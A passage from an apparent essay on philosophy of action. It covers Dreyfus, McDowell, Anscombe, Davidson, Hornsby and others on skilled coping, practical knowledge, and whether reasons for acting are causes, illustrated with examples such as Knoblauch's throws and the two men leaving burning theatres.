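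According to Dreyfus and Kelly, Dennett would count the width of the grip as an expression of belief, which creates a problem for him. If the grip expresses a belief, then the subject believes that the discs are the same size. But she says that they are different sizes, so she believes that too, and the investigator must call her irrational, which seems an odd way to describe someone picking up a disc. If the grip doesn't express a belief, then only what she says can show how her mind is directed at the discs, which seems too restrictive. Dreyfus and Kelly avoid the problem by saying that her hand is directed at the disc without her having any belief about its size. They call this "motor intentionality", where "intentionality" has its philosophical sense of being directed at something.

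Later researchers have questioned whether grasping is immune to the illusion. Volker Franz and his colleagues argued in 2000 that the comparison had been unfair, because subjects compared the two discs with each other when they judged their sizes but reached for only one at a time. When Franz's team matched the tasks more closely, the illusion affected grip about as much as it affected judgement. Defenders of the original result suggested that subjects were treating the surrounding circles as obstacles, which might alter their grip in a way that looked like an effect of the illusion. Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 144 participants in four laboratories. They found that the illusion did affect grasping, and that obstacle avoidance could not explain the effect.

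If these later results are right, the Titchener circles are a poor example for Dreyfus and Kelly. The illusion would affect a person's grip as well as her sight, so her grip wouldn't conflict with what she says, and nobody would have to choose between calling her irrational and ignoring her grip. Other movements might still conflict with people's judgements, so a better example could bring the dilemma back.

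Even then, Dennett could deny that the grip expresses a belief and still use it as evidence. Unlike the button presses that he treats as assertions, the distance between finger and thumb has no prearranged meaning. An investigator could record the grip as behaviour that needs explaining, alongside what the subject says. *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* goes further and recommends that researchers use other behaviour, as well as verbal reports, as data about the mind. But Dennett cannot comfortably treat every action as expressing a belief. If he does hold that view, as Dreyfus and Kelly say, they have given him a good reason to drop it.

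### Whether the skilled person feels anything

The charge that Dennett leaves out experience assumes that absorbed coping involves experience. Dan Zahavi (2012), a Danish phenomenologist, doubts that Dreyfus can consistently say that it does. In *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, he points out that Dreyfus elsewhere compares absorbed coping to flying along an airport's radio beam. The pilot hears a warning signal only when the plane strays off course, and experiences nothing while it stays on the beam. Dreyfus also likens Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers.

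If skill at its best is like this, the swimmer has no experiences, so a list of them could not leave anything out. The painting might still work as an example, since the visitor starts too close to it and the tension she feels could be equivalent to the warning signal. The streetcar might too, until the runner catches it. But then solicitations would signal only that something needs correcting, and would play no part in a performance that is going perfectly.

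Zahavi finds a further difficulty in Dreyfus and Kelly's 2007 paper. They accept Dennett's view that nobody can have a qualitative experience, such as a pain, without believing that she is having it. They also say that a solicitation disappears if the person believes she is having it. It follows that solicitations are not qualitative experiences, and Zahavi cannot see why a felt pull should have no qualitative character.

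He wonders whether Dreyfus is really offering a heterophenomenology of mindless coping. At his most extreme, Dreyfus describes what it is like to be absorbed in an activity while denying that it is like anything. The comparison with Dennett is instructive, but Dennett's doubts about qualia apply to experience in general, while Dreyfus's denial covers only coping that is going well.

The simplest remedy would be for Dreyfus and Kelly to withdraw what they conceded to Dennett. If a person can feel something without believing that she feels it, a solicitation can be an ordinary felt experience, and their objection to the catalogue becomes consistent. Zahavi defends a view of this kind. He thinks that if absorbed coping involves any experience, the person has some awareness of that experience as her own. This awareness requires neither concepts nor language, and infants and many animals have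 it too.

Dreyfus would resist, because he thinks the self disappears in absorbed coping. Zahavi traces this view to a demanding idea of what a mind is. Dreyfus ties the mind to concepts, thoughts and reasons, finds none of these in absorbed coping, and concludes that the coping is mindless. McDowell makes the same connection but thinks absorbed coping involves all three.

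## The view that the agent's reasons are in the action

McDowell's view that a fielder's reasons are at work in her run has a precedent in Anscombe, who approached the matter through a question one person might ask another.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. If someone asks the fielder why she is running, she can say "to catch the ball". If they ask why she flinched, she can say that a bang startled her, but that explains the flinch without giving a reason for acting.

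The question doesn't apply if she answers "I didn't know I was doing that", but it does if she answers "no particular reason", because she then accepts that she might have had a reason and says that she had none. People who doodle in meetings often say they do it for no particular reason.

Anscombe wanted to pick out intentional actions without relying on the word "intentional", so she began with things that people know about themselves without observation, such as whether their knee is bent, which most people can tell without looking. Richard Moran argues in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’* (2004) that this example is a poor guide to her main idea. Practical knowledge, Anscombe's term for an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, is supposed to be "the cause of what it understands", a phrase that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, but knowing that my knee is bent plays no part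 in making it bent.

*Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* (Schwenkler, 2015) explains how an agent's knowledge can make her movements an action without being what sets her hand moving. Its example is Vashti, who is moving her hand, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and preparing her daughter's breakfast. If we ask why she is doing any of the first three, she mentions the next. She is moving her hand because she is cracking an egg, in the sense that the movement is her means of cracking it. The cracking doesn't come first and cause the movement, the way an axe strike makes a tree fall. Her movements make up a single action because she understands them as steps towards breakfast, much as a string of sounds needs more than its acoustic properties to mean something.

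On this account, a reason doesn't have to be a thought that came before the action. Whether Vashti planned the soufflé the night before or started it on a whim, her answers describe an order that, in Anscombe's words, "is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

She also cannot create that order just by describing it. Anscombe imagines a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. She asks whether people can determine what their intentions are just by stating them. If the man had waited for a day when everyone was at home, we would have good reason to doubt him.

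### Two lists

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists match, but the man uses his list to guide what he buys, while the detective uses his to record it.

Suppose the shopper's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine. He can't put this right by changing the list. He has to go back to the shop, because his mistake was in what he did. (If the shop had run out of butter, or he had changed his mind, the list and the basket would differ, but he wouldn't have made this mistake.) If the detective's list says "butter" when the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct the list, because his mistake was in the record. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains.

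Anscombe applies the same distinction to what people say about their actions. A man says "now I press button A" and presses button B. His statement is false because he pressed the wrong button, not because he looked at his finger and misjudged where it was. He corrects the mistake by pressing A, whereas an onlooker who had said "he is pressing A" would have to withdraw the statement.

The shopping list isn't a perfect model for this. Moran points out that it fits what someone is going to do better than what they are doing now, since people write their lists before they shop. But an action takes time, and what a shopper thinks he is doing continues to guide him as he acts. For example, if he notices the margarine while still in the queue, he can swap it.

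So when an agent says what she is doing, she isn't ordinarily giving an observer's report. Anscombe imagines opening a window when someone calls out to ask what the noise is. She answers "opening the window", and she counts this as knowledge because it is true: the body that speaks the words is opening the window. On her view, agents still need their senses. Someone painting a wall yellow has to look at the wall, and she may see that she has missed a patch. But she doesn't discover that she is painting by seeing the yellow spread, as a passer-by might.

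This matters for Dennett's method, which treats what subjects say as a record of what they believe. If the fielder calls "mine!" as she runs, an investigator can write down that she believes she is going to catch the ball. That would be accurate, but it would leave out that she is also settling what she will do.

Her later statement to her teammate, "I saw where it would land and ran there," is different because it describes how she did it, and she says it after the run is over. If a recording of her eye movements showed that she hadn't seen the landing place first, she would have to correct her statement, not the catch. Although she is the agent, like Anscombe's shopper, her statement is a record of what happened, like the detective's list, and Anscombe's argument gives her no special authority over it. Anscombe herself says that an agent may clearly know only what she is bringing about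 at a distance, and not the movements by which she does it.

The distinction between the two kinds of statement doesn't always match the distinction between what an agent does and how she does it. If a coach has told a player to keep her elbow high, and she says "I'm keeping my elbow high" as she throws, then keeping it high is part of what she intends to do. If her elbow drops, the mistake is in her throw rather than in what she said.

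### When the agent is wrong

Someone might object that if the man at the buttons can be wrong about which button he is pressing, we have no reason to say that he ever knows this without looking.

One reply is that knowledge doesn't have to be infallible. People sometimes misread a clock, but they usually know the time by looking at it. When the man presses A as he meant to, he knows that he is pressing A. When he presses B, he doesn't know what he is doing under that description, but he isn't pressing B intentionally either, so the case doesn't show that someone can act intentionally without knowing it. This reply is better than saying that he knows only what he intends and has to find out the rest by observation, which Anscombe called a "mad account". She wanted the agent's knowledge to include the opening of the window, and Eylem Ozaltun, writing on a later section of *Intention*, also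 reads her as talking about knowledge of what happens.

Davidson's example of the carbon copier is harder to answer. A man presses hard on a stack of carbon paper, intending to make ten legible copies. He has no confidence that the impression is reaching the bottom sheet, but it is. He seems to be making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. For many years philosophers took this example to refute the claim that a person who does something intentionally must know that she is doing it.

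Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, sets out a recent defence by Michael Thompson and Will Small, who say the story leaves out the crucial detail that copying normally allows for second attempts. The man writes, checks the bottom sheet and, if he has only seven copies, writes again on a smaller stack. He can know that he is making ten copies even if the first attempt won't be enough, just as a driver who takes a wrong turning can still know that she is driving to a friend's house. If he has only one attempt, Thompson and Small agree that he doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they say that he then succeeds by luck, like someone who wins a lottery, and doesn't make the copies intentionally.

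Kirley accepts that luck can stop a success from being intentional, but thinks Thompson and Small have confused luck with surprise. In a game where a player chooses a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up, a win is likely and unsurprising but not intentional. A dancer who has mastered a difficult move in practice may walk on stage convinced that she will get it wrong. If she gets it right, she will be astonished, but she will have done it intentionally, because she succeeded by knowing how to do the move, even though she was too nervous to see that she knew. The copier with one attempt is more like the dancer than the player, since he could make ten copies again in similar conditions.

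Thompson and Small's defence works well for ordinary copying, but the dancer's case shows that the strict claim is too strong, because a person can do something intentionally while doubting that she is doing it.

Schwenkler offers a more modest version. He allows that people can be mistaken about what they are intentionally doing or fail to know it, and that they sometimes know it only through perception. Their knowledge is practical because they use it to guide what they are doing. Someone icing a cake sees the line drifting to the left and moves her hand to correct it. Her knowledge depends on her eyes, but unlike an onlooker's, it helps produce the line it is about. This version gives up some of Anscombe's claims but keeps the difference between the shopper and the detective.

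### McDowell and Dreyfus

In 2005, Dreyfus used his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association to attack what he called the "Myth of the Mental". His main target was McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994), which argues that people's conceptual capacities operate in experience itself and not only in the judgements they base on it. They exchanged papers in the journal *Inquiry* in 2007, and each wrote a chapter for Joseph Schear's 2013 edited volume on their debate.

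Some of the early disagreement was a misunderstanding. Dreyfus assumed that concepts had to be general, and that a person who used them would therefore be applying rules instead of responding to her situation. McDowell replied that concepts can be specific to a situation. Dreyfus also thought that McDowell saw the mind as detached from bodily activity. According to McDowell, the detached mind is the real myth. As Zahavi recounts, he accused Dreyfus of accepting this myth by assuming that anything done without detachment must be done without the mind. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) accepted both corrections but thought that a serious disagreement remained.

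McDowell's example in the 2007 exchange is a woman who, on the spur of the moment, catches a Frisbee that flies towards her as she crosses a park. A dog might do much the same, but McDowell says that the woman, unlike the dog, realises a concept of a thing to do, namely catching this. To "realise" a concept here means to put it into effect, and she can do that without having considered it beforehand. She needn't also have a concept of each movement her arm and fingers make in catching it. If someone asks why she caught it, she can answer, even if she only says that she felt like it.

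McDowell takes her ability to answer as a sign that catching the Frisbee was already the act of a rational agent. The question only prompts her to put into words what she was doing. She doesn't have to infer a plausible motive from her own behavior, as she might from a stranger's. McDowell adapts Kant's "I think" and says that action always involves an "I do".

Dreyfus answers that having a capacity isn't the same as using it. The woman can give reasons and think about herself, and she sometimes does, but it doesn't follow that these capacities are "operative" whenever she acts. Dreyfus calls this inference a category mistake and says he can find no argument for it. Sean Kelly, whom Gehrman and Schwenkler quote in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, compares it to a child thinking that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time he opens the door.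 Similarly, if we find a reason every time we ask for one, our asking may have produced it.

To decide between them, we need to know what a capacity would do if it operated unnoticed. It might plausibly affect when the person stops. Suppose the woman lets the Frisbee go by because she sees that a small child is about to catch it, or the fielder stops because the umpire calls the play dead. If such considerations can stop an action at any moment, the agent's understanding of what she is doing seems to have been controlling it all along.

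Dreyfus can use the warning signal in his radio-beam comparison to explain why a person stops. She starts to monitor herself only when her brain, comparing her performance with earlier ones, detects that something is wrong. This explanation fits a stumble very well but fits the umpire's call less well, because the fielder's run may be going perfectly when she hears the call. She stops because there is no longer any point in catching the ball, and to see that, she has to understand what she was running for.

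On this point Dreyfus is closer to McDowell than his slogans suggest. He says that when someone eats dinner or goes for a walk, there is always an "I" that plans and starts the overall action. He denies only that we experience an "I" in the smaller activities that contribute to it, such as shaping a hand to fit a doorknob. McDowell doesn't say that the woman realises a separate concept for each movement of her fingers. They largely agree about the catch but disagree about how to describe the movements that contribute to it.

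Dreyfus also argues that a skilled person who explains an action afterwards is reconstructing it, and that her reconstruction doesn't describe what guided her. White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, quotes him as denying that reasons are even implicit in expert coping. White illustrates Dreyfus's approach by comparing philosophers who study action to people who try to understand a car engine by looking under the bonnet after it has stalled, when they should have studied it running.

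Schear's chapter in the 2013 volume gives this argument more structure, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A person can give a reason only about something definite. She can judge that spring has begun, or walk across the street, because she can think about spring or about crossing the street. But Dreyfus says that an expert who is fully absorbed in acting is merged into a field of forces that attract and repel her. If so, her experience contains nothing that she could pick out and hold on to, even in memory. On this view, when she later says "I saw a gap and went for it", she is adding a gap that was not part of her experience.

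This argument doesn't hold for every answer. The fielder could have said, while still running or even before the batter hit the ball, that she was trying to catch it, and then there was nothing to reconstruct. Composing an account later doesn't make it false either. Bergamin (2016), who defends Dreyfus, says that practical experience has to be translated before it can become the content of conceptual thought, but a translation can be good or bad. To show that an expert's explanation misrepresents what guided her, Dreyfus would need evidence about that explanation, which a general account of flow doesn't supply.

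He has some suggestive cases. The basketball player Larry Bird said that he had often passed the ball and not realised it until a moment later. By Anscombe's test, "I didn't know I was doing that" rules out the question "Why?", so those passes weren't intentional under that description. That is odd, since passing was one of the skills people admired him for. Anscombe could answer that Bird knew he was playing basketball and trying to set up a shot, and that he passed in the course of doing so. But then the knowledge she attributes to him is fairly general and doesn't include the particular pass.

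If the question does not apply to absorbed skill at all, experts begin to look like iron filings near a magnet, as Gehrman and Schwenkler put it. They try to avoid this on Dreyfus's behalf by comparing two drives to work. On Monday the driver is rested and attentive, changes gear smoothly and judges the yellow lights well. On Tuesday he argues with his spouse by text message, grinds the gears, nearly runs a red light and parks at the office before remembering an appointment across town. They say that he was absorbed in driving on Monday and in the argument on Tuesday, and that both he and a passenger could notice the difference.

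They are surely right about the passenger. But besides the trouble with the gears on Tuesday, the driver went to the office by mistake, and he would have been just as mistaken if he had driven there skilfully. We can describe that mistake only by mentioning where he was supposed to go, so even Dreyfus's defenders need something like the shopper's list.

### Knoblauch's throw

The debate's most famous example is Chuck Knoblauch, who played second base for the New York Yankees in the late 1990s. A second baseman often has to pick up a ground ball and throw it to a teammate at first base before the batter gets there. The throw is short and one of the easiest in professional baseball. Knoblauch had been an excellent infielder, but he lost the ability to make this throw reliably, and some of his throws went into the stands.

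In *The Return of the Myth of the Mental* (2007), Dreyfus argues that people who monitor what they are doing as they do it perform competently at best. His main example is Knoblauch, who, on Dreyfus's reading, lost his skill at throwing because he had begun to pay attention to it. Dreyfus adds that Knoblauch could still make difficult plays, which left him no time to think, but failed on the easy ones. Dreyfus asks why paying attention would make things worse if an "I" had been quietly monitoring every throw from the beginning.

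McDowell accepts that Knoblauch was probably thinking about his throwing, but describes the trouble differently. When Knoblauch was playing well, throwing to first was a single action, and he didn't have to perform the movements of his arm and wrist separately. Later he tried to do some of those movements as separate actions, which could wreck a throw in the way that thinking about each finger can wreck a piano scale. In his 2013 chapter McDowell says that, even at his best, Knoblauch knew that he was throwing to first base and that he was doing it to get the runner out, so throwing well didn't require him to be unaware of what he was doing.

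Dreyfus found this explanation convincing for throws as wild as Knoblauch's. He still thought that milder kinds of monitoring do harm, and that even noticing that things are going well can break the flow. Experiments can test that claim about performance, and McDowell doesn't have to deny it, because a player can know that he is throwing to first base without monitoring himself, just as someone mid-sentence knows which language she is speaking.

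Both readings assume that Knoblauch's problem came from thinking about his throw. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, challenges this in the same volume, noting that Knoblauch never said so. She also describes dancers who whisper instructions to themselves, such as "stretch-lift-whoosh", and finds performances on autopilot dull. If she is right about Knoblauch, he may have been thinking about his throw because it had already started to go wrong. His success with harder throws wouldn't settle this, since a player with more time to throw may also feel more anxious. The case therefore illustrates both theories without giving much support to either.

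Whatever the diagnosis, Knoblauch had the same reason for his good throws as for his bad ones. Each time he was trying to get the runner out, and he would have said so. His reason therefore can't explain why one throw reached the first baseman's glove and the next hit a spectator.

### What "to get the runner out" explains

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues against McDowell that experts can always offer banal facts about what they were doing, but these facts don't capture the detailed sensitivities that explain why someone performed a particular action at a particular time. McDowell asserts that experts know what they are doing, but the reviewer thinks he never deals with this problem.

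Even a banal answer can explain a good deal. "To get the runner out" explains why Knoblauch threw the ball instead of holding it, and why he threw it to first base. We can also infer from it what he would have done in other circumstances. If the umpire had already called the batter out, he would have kept the ball. If the runner on third had broken for home, he might have thrown there. Someone who had measured the movement of every joint in his arm during the throw, but didn't know the rules of baseball, couldn't predict any of this.

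The answer sounds banal mainly because anyone who knows baseball could have given it for him, but it would be the most useful thing he could tell a visitor who had never seen a game.

The player's reason for throwing the ball doesn't explain why he let go when he did or how he allowed for being off balance. Explaining why the throw succeeded requires explaining these adjustments, and neither Anscombe nor McDowell shows that his reasons could do that. McDowell could argue that the player can form concepts of the adjustments by pointing to them. In his view, someone who sees a shade of colour that she has no name for can still remember it and reason about it. Likewise, a player might think of a movement as "throwing like this". But he may still have no idea what controlled the movement, in which case "I threw it like this" describes what he did without explaining how he managed it.

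Rouse, another contributor to the 2013 volume, thinks that McDowell and Dreyfus can both be right. He distinguishes the claim that concepts are present and operative in a performance from the claim that we can properly assess the performance by rational standards, as when we say that a player threw to the wrong base. Rouse takes Dreyfus to be disputing the first claim and McDowell to be defending the second. This would reconcile the two views, but McDowell would have to give up a lot, because he claims that the player's rationality is at work in the throw, not just that we can judge the throw by rational standards. The reviewer adds that such judgements are too coarse to capture what makes an expert's action succeed.

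The dispute is hardest to settle for choices between the purpose and the fine adjustments, such as the player's choice to throw sidearm or to wait half a second before throwing. Taylor Carman, in the same volume, gives the example of conversation, where people respond to tempo and mood in ways they would struggle to describe. Suppose a speaker pauses at exactly the right moment and a friend asks her why. She might say that she wanted to let the point sink in. McDowell would expect her to be able to say something true, and he makes the same claim about a chess master's move. Dreyfus would suspect that she had made up her answer to suit the question.

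Neither of them can be right about all such answers, and we can often check. Suppose the player says he threw sidearm because he had no time to straighten up. If that was his reason, he should usually throw overarm when he has more time. If he throws sidearm from the same position however much time he has, his answer is probably a reconstruction, even if he gave it immediately and in good faith. An expert's later choices can likewise show that her answer was right, even if she needed several minutes to find the words for what she was responding to.

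"To get the runner out" would easily pass this test. A physiologist's account of the timing of his wrist could also be true, and neither explanation would make the other unnecessary.

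## The view that there are several things to explain

Knoblauch's wish to get the runner out and the timing of his wrist can both help to explain a throw, because people who ask about a throw may want to know different things. Some philosophers think that much of the argument about explaining action comes from forgetting this. In their view, each side picks one question and faults the other for not giving the kind of answer that question calls for.

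### Why she did it and why it happened

In *Agency and Actions*, Jennifer Hornsby (2004) separates two similar-sounding questions: why someone did what she did, and why the event of her doing it occurred. Hornsby imagines a woman who offers a friend aspirins. Anyone who asks why wants to learn something about the woman that makes the offer understandable, for example that she wanted to relieve his headache. They rarely want to know why the event of her offering the aspirins occurred.

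Hornsby argues against what she calls the "standard story". In this story, actions are bodily movements, and an agent's desire for some end and her belief about how to reach it cause and "rationalize" the movement. Davidson uses "rationalize" to mean explaining an action by giving the agent's reason for it, not making excuses for it.

Her best case against the story is a woman who spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer. She might slip a sleeping tablet into the lead performer's drink, or she might not turn up. "She wanted revenge" explains what she did equally well in both cases. But if she didn't turn up, no movement of her body was the spoiling of the show, so her desire can't have caused such a movement. The same goes for someone who lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want to talk.

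So explaining why someone did something can't always mean explaining why an event occurred. Hornsby goes further and says that even when there is an event, we don't explain its occurrence, which is harder to accept. If the woman drugged the drink, her wish for revenge explains why she did it, but it also seems to explain why there was a drugging that evening, since without the wish there wouldn't have been one. The difference between the two questions is clearer in the details of an event. If the cap on the aspirin bottle was stiff, that helps explain why the offer came a minute late, but nobody would mention the cap in explaining why she made the offer.

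Constantine Sandis, who builds on Hornsby's distinction, says that philosophers and historians have conflated the two questions. They assume that the reasons for which people act are reasons why their actions occur. He calls this the "Conflating View of Reasons". They also assume, more generally, that whatever explains why an agent did something explains why the event of her doing it occurred. The woman who stayed at home is a counterexample to the general assumption. Whether the narrower assumption holds depends on what we say about people who act on false beliefs.

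Ordinary wording contributes to the confusion. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, points out that BSE (mad cow disease) may be the reason for a cow's death but can't be the cow's reason for dying. The distinction is easier to miss with people, because "the reason for her choice" can mean either a person's own reason or anything else that led her to choose.

One of Sandis's examples is Professor Moody, who believes that he marks essays purely on merit, although his marks vary with his mood. He gives an essay a low mark because he finds its reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, but in another mood he might have found it imaginative. Sandis holds that Moody's reason for the low mark was that the reference was pedestrian, as he saw it. A psychologist might say that the mood was his real reason, but for Sandis the mood explains why Moody saw the reference that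 way and why this carried weight with him. Sandis describes the agent's reason as "nested" in such facts.

That is right about Moody as Sandis describes him, but a real Moody might be different. Suppose he gives a low mark to whatever he reads in a bad mood, and thinks of the complaint about Iglesias only when he has to write a comment. Then the complaint didn't guide the mark. Sandis accepts a test of this kind, on which a stated reason is idle only if the other factor would have produced the same action whatever the agent took his reason to be. He thinks most everyday reasons pass this test, including those that shoppers gave for choosing stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), but only experiments can show how many do.

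### Raising an arm and an arm's rising

The verb "move" has two uses, as in "I moved the fork" and "the fork moved". Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, argues that the phrase "bodily movement" inherits both. It can refer to the fielder's raising her arm, which is an action, or to her arm's rising, which Alvarez calls a motion.

Davidson held that the fielder's raising her arm and her arm's rising are the same event. Alvarez thinks this can't be right, because to raise an arm is to cause it to rise, so on Davidson's view causing an event would be the same thing as the event caused. Davidson himself noticed that the rising takes place where the arm is, while the raising seems to involve the whole person, but he didn't regard this difficulty about location as decisive.

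Alvarez uses the distinction against a popular way of fitting reasons into a scientific picture of the world. She opposes the argument that mental states are brain states, brain states cause bodily movements, and some of these movements are actions, so mental states cause actions. She replies that brain states cause motions, such as the arm's rising. On her account, the action is the agent's causing of that motion, and the argument hasn't shown that anything in the brain causes the action.

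A defender of Davidson could answer that when an agent causes her arm to rise, her causing it consists of events inside her that we describe by their effect, much as we call a shot a killing because of the death that follows. In that case neuroscience might be able to explain the action after all. But even if Alvarez is wrong about which events are identical, she is right that the two explanations answer different questions. A complete record of the nerve signals to the fielder's shoulder would show why her arm rose as fast as it did, but not whether she was reaching for the ball or waving a teammate away.

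### Davidson's challenge

When Davidson published *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. Several of his opponents had written for a series of short monographs that he later called "small red books". In *One Fell Swoop*, Sandis (2015) complains that Davidson dismissed these writers as a group and that later philosophers overlooked useful distinctions in their work as a result. But Davidson had an argument that most of these opponents had trouble answering.

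Many of these writers, influenced by the later Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Once we learn that he is signalling, we see the movement as part of driving, with its rules and conventions, and it no longer puzzles us.

Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes the action in this way. But in the version of the paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he objects that the pattern leaves something out. The driver is approaching a turn and knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is how to do it. He therefore has a reason to raise his arm, and he raises it, but this doesn't show that he raised it for that reason.

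Suppose he has also seen a friend on the pavement and wants to greet her. He now has two reasons to raise his arm, and either would make sense of his doing so. If he raised it only to greet her, then "he was signalling" is a false explanation, even though he had a reason to signal and did exactly what signalling requires. What makes greeting her, rather than signalling, the reason he acted on?

Davidson replied that a reason explains an action only if "the agent performed the action because he had the reason". He challenged his opponents to say what that "because" means if it isn't causal. On his account, the driver's wish to greet his friend and his belief that raising his arm was a way to do so caused him to raise it, while his wish to signal and the belief that went with it did not. As Fritts says in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, a theory has to connect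 an agent's reasons with what she actually does as well as what she ought to do.

Davidson later found that causation isn't enough. He imagined a climber who wants to be safer and believes he would be if he let go of a rope. This belief and desire would have given him a reason to let go, but they unnerve him so much that his grip loosens without his intending it. The belief and desire have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out that way. If we say they must cause it "by way of his reasoning about what to do", we are explaining acting for a reason in terms of itself.

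### An answer without causes

The most developed alternative is "teleological": it explains actions by their goals. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that the driver raised his arm in order to greet his friend, and that "in order to" need not be translated into talk of causes. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* gives Davidson's probable reply, which is to accept the statement and analyse it in terms of beliefs and desires that cause the action in the right way. If Wilson and Sehon reject that analysis, they still have to explain what makes it true that the driver's goal was to greet and not to signal.

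Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* offers three considerations for judging whether an agent was directing his behaviour towards a goal. The first is whether he acted in a way that suited the goal, given his circumstances and beliefs. The second is whether the goal was of value to him. The third is what he would have done if things had been different. If he was pursuing the goal, and reaching it had required him to do something else, then other things being equal he would have done that instead.

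The driver valued both goals, and raising his arm served both, so whether he was greeting his friend or signalling depends on what he would have done in a different situation. Suppose his friend had been looking the other way, so that he could greet her only by calling out. If he would have called out and kept his hand on the wheel, he was greeting her. If he would have raised his arm anyway, he was probably signalling. People ordinarily settle such questions this way, and they need no theory about what goes on inside the driver to do so.

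The method fails when an agent has a second reason that he didn't act on but would have acted on in other circumstances. Suppose the driver raised his arm only to greet his friend, but he is careful and would have signalled at the same spot if she hadn't been there to distract him. If greeting her had required a shout, he would have shouted, and he would also have raised his arm to signal. What he would have done fits both goals, though he acted on only one. A causalist can reply that only one of his desires actually led him to raise his arm, whatever he might have done otherwise. But she still can't say what distinguishes the driver from the climber. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, calls the dispute a stalemate for much the same reasons. Causalists have no causal account of what makes a chain of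 causes deviant, and teleologists have trouble with counterfactual situations.

Hieronymi tries to find a form of explanation that both sides could accept. On her account, the agent takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, thereby intends to act, and carries out that intention. The driver had two considerations available but settled the question by one of them. The climber never settled the question of whether to let go. Since Hieronymi allows that people can face a question implicitly, her account needn't imply that the fielder deliberated before she ran. She concedes that her account may be an analysis of acting for a reason, which will explain something only once someone has said what settling a question and carrying out an intention involve.

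The teleological answer has a deeper difficulty, even when the test gives a clear result. If the driver would have acted differently had his goal been different, then his action depends on his goal, and dependence of this kind is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by "cause". Sehon argues that teleological explanations can't be reduced to causal ones like those of physical science. Stoutland objects, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, that causal explanations don't have to be of that kind, and that many everyday explanations of behaviour are causal in a different sense.

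The non-causal answer therefore explains a good deal about how to find out which reason someone acted on, but it doesn't fully meet Davidson's challenge. The challenge also proves less than Davidson wanted. Alvarez distinguishes the claim that explanations by reasons are causal from the claim that a reason is a mental state or event that causes a bodily movement. The driver's case supports only the first, weaker claim. Hornsby, too, accepts only the first claim. She counts "she did it because she wanted revenge" as a causal statement, and one that hardly needs defending, but rejects "her desire caused a movement of her body".

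### Two men leave a theatre

Causalists who identify reasons with mental states have another argument, which starts from mistakes. Martin leaves a theatre because it is on fire. Across the road, Paul leaves another theatre because he thinks that it is on fire, but he is wrong. The argument goes as follows:

1. There is no fire in Paul's theatre, so a fire can't explain why he leaves.
2. His belief that there is a fire does explain it.
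3. Martin has the same belief, and he would have left even if it had been false.
4. So Martin's belief explains why he leaves, and the fire doesn't.
5. So the reasons for which people act are always beliefs.

Davidson comes close to this view, although he always pairs the belief with a desire or some other favourable attitude. In his example, you step on my toes and I step on yours in return. He says that what you did explains my action only if I believed you had done it, and that "the belief alone, true or false, explains my action".

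The fire can explain why Martin left even if his belief explains it too. A smoke alarm may ring because of a fire or because an engineer is testing it. The same current might sound the bell in both cases, but when there is a fire, the fire explains the ringing. Similarly, Martin believed that there was a fire because there was one and he had smelled the smoke. The fire explains why he left by explaining why he believed what he did. It also explains why three hundred strangers left at the same time, which his belief alone doesn't.

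The last step confuses reasons why with agents' reasons. Paul's belief is a reason why he left, but his own reason was about the fire, just as Erin's was about the meeting. A belief can be an agent's own reason only in unusual circumstances, as in Hieronymi's example of someone who leaves a room because the congregation has asked everyone who doesn't share its beliefs to go.

Dancy wanted the agent's own reason to be what explains the action. Hieronymi traces this to a worry that the fire will otherwise seem dispensable, even in Martin's case. Dancy later gave up the view that a falsehood can explain an action, but his treatment of Martin doesn't depend on it. He calls Martin's belief an "enabling condition" of the explanation, not a part of it. In the same way, a letter can explain why someone visits her aunt only if she can read, but we don't usually mention that she can.

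For Alvarez, every reason is a fact, including the reason that explains why Paul left. The phrase "his believing that the theatre was on fire" can refer to a mental state or to the fact that he believed it. She argues that in an explanation it refers to the fact, because we can always replace it with "the fact that he believed it". If a man refuses cake because he is diabetic, we might call his being diabetic a medical fact, but it is the same kind of thing as any other fact. Likewise, a psychological fact is a fact about someone's mind, not an item inside it. The supposed fire was only an "apparent reason" for Paul, meaning something he took to be true and treated as a reason.

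Alvarez also suggests that explanations of action have no single correct form. We can explain why Martin left by citing the fire, his knowledge of it, or his goal of getting out alive. The best choice depends on what the person asking already knows. Martin's wife, who was at home, needs to hear about the fire. A fire officer who knows about the fire but wonders why Martin left before the alarm needs to hear that he had smelled smoke.

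This freedom has limits, because nobody can truthfully explain why Paul left by citing a fire. Sandis is therefore right that a reason for which someone acts need not be a reason why he acted. He also thinks that it never is, even when the agent is right, because only truths about the agent's reasons, and not the reasons themselves, explain the action. This seems too strong, because in the smoke alarm example the fire was both what Martin acted on and part of the explanation of why he left.

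### Matching answers to questions

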